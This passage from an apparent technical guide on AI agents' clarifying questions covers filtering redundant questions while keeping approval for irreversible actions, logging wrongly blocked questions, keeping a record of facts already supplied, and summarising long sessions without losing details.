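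Scoring questions by a measure of information leads to the same error. When a shopper in the study wanted to exchange some trainers, asking whether they still wanted the grey leather pair in size 10 received a training reward of −0.05, while asking how they wanted to pay received 0.65. The researchers call the confirmation redundant, and the shopper did reply that this was what they had asked for. But the agent still has to ask if the shop's rules require a final "yes".

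A system that screens an agent's questions should check what the agent is about to do rather than how it words the question. The developer lists the actions that need approval because they are irreversible or because a policy requires it. If the agent's next action is on the list, the system lets it ask for permission unless the user has explicitly waived approval. This need not let through many extra questions, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. However, that estimate is based on Claude's reading of isolated actions, and it doesn't count reversible actions that need approval only because of a policy.

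Even without confirmations, a check that is right most of the time can block more good questions than redundant ones if redundant questions are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of redundant questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. If 20 of every 100 questions are redundant, it blocks 16 of them along with 4 good ones. If only 5 are redundant, it blocks 4 of them and about 5 good ones. An agent that seldom asks redundant questions may be better off without the check.

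### What to log

Users can't complain about a question they never saw, so wrong blocks will go unnoticed unless the developer looks for them. For every question the agent drafts, the log should contain:

- the question, the verdict and the passage the check quoted
- the context at that moment, or a way to rebuild it
- the agent's next action, and whether it needed approval
- any later attempt by the agent to ask the same thing
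- any correction, cancellation or complaint from the user in the next few turns

A simple program can check daily for wrongly blocked confirmations by searching for a blocked question followed by an action that needed approval, with no user message in between. In the airline example, it would find the booking change straight after the block.

For ordinary questions, the developer can send users a random sample of the questions the check blocked and compare their replies with the passages the check quoted. If the developer sends 50 of 1,000 blocked questions and 4 replies contradict the quoted passages, about 8% of the blocks were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 19%. Users will have to answer up to 50 needless questions, so it makes sense to do this for a few weeks after a change and then stop. This method cannot detect wrongly blocked confirmations, because most users will say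 "yes", which agrees with the check even though the agent still needed their confirmation.

The questions that reach users also need monitoring, because the check will miss some redundant ones. A simple search of users' replies for phrases such as "as I said" or "see above" can find some of these. A judge model can then look for other faults in a sample of whole runs, and the flags that Pu and colleagues publish are a useful starting point. One flag marks an agent that asks three or more questions in the first tenth of a run without exploring at all, a pattern that a rule to read first should prevent.

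### A record of facts already supplied

In a long session, a fact the agent needs may be hundreds of pages back, and searching for it each time is slow and unreliable. Instead, a model can extract any new facts after each message from the user, and the software can store them in a list outside the conversation. Before each step, the software adds the current list to the end of the agent's context.

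| Fact | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python version | 3.9 | User, turn 4 | Replaced at turn 31 |
| Python version | 3.11 | User, turn 31 | Current |
| Permission to edit the test files | Given, for this task only | User, turn 12 | Current |

The source column lets the agent or the check return to the exact words in case the extraction went wrong. Without the status column, an agent could confidently act on version 3.9 from the record, whereas an agent with no record would at least have asked. That mistake is worse than a redundant question. For the same reason, permissions need their limits written next to them, so that the agent doesn't treat consent to one edit as consent to all edits.

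Passwords and access tokens should stay out of the record, because the software copies the record into every later step. The record can instead note that the user has supplied a credential and where the agent can use it, while a separate store holds the secret. This case is worth handling because requests for missing credentials caused 12% of Claude Code's stops.

There is little direct evidence that such a record reduces redundant questions. The closest evidence is an experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which repeating all the facts at the end of a conversation recovered about half of the lost performance. That suggests a record will help, but it won't stop an agent from asking out of habit when the answer is already in its context.

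### Shortening a long session safely

Each time the software summarises the older turns of a long session, it may lose a fact, and the losses add up because later summaries build on earlier ones. If a summary keeps any given detail 95% of the time, the detail survives ten rounds only about 60% of the time. Small, exact details such as exit codes and version numbers are probably most at risk, because they seem unimportant to the overall story.

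The surest protection is to copy the record of facts across word for word instead of summarising it. The software should also keep the full transcript on disk and give the agent a tool to search it, so that the agent can still find facts missing from the summary. The pre-send check can use the same transcript to catch questions about facts that the software removed. These questions are not redundant by the definition used here, but they annoy the user just as much.

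A developer can test the summariser separately from the agent by turning each fact recorded before a summary into a question and checking whether a model can answer it from the summary alone. If the model can't, the software can restore that fact before the agent continues. Running this test on old sessions shows which kinds of detail the summariser tends to drop, and an instruction in its prompt to keep them may then be enough.
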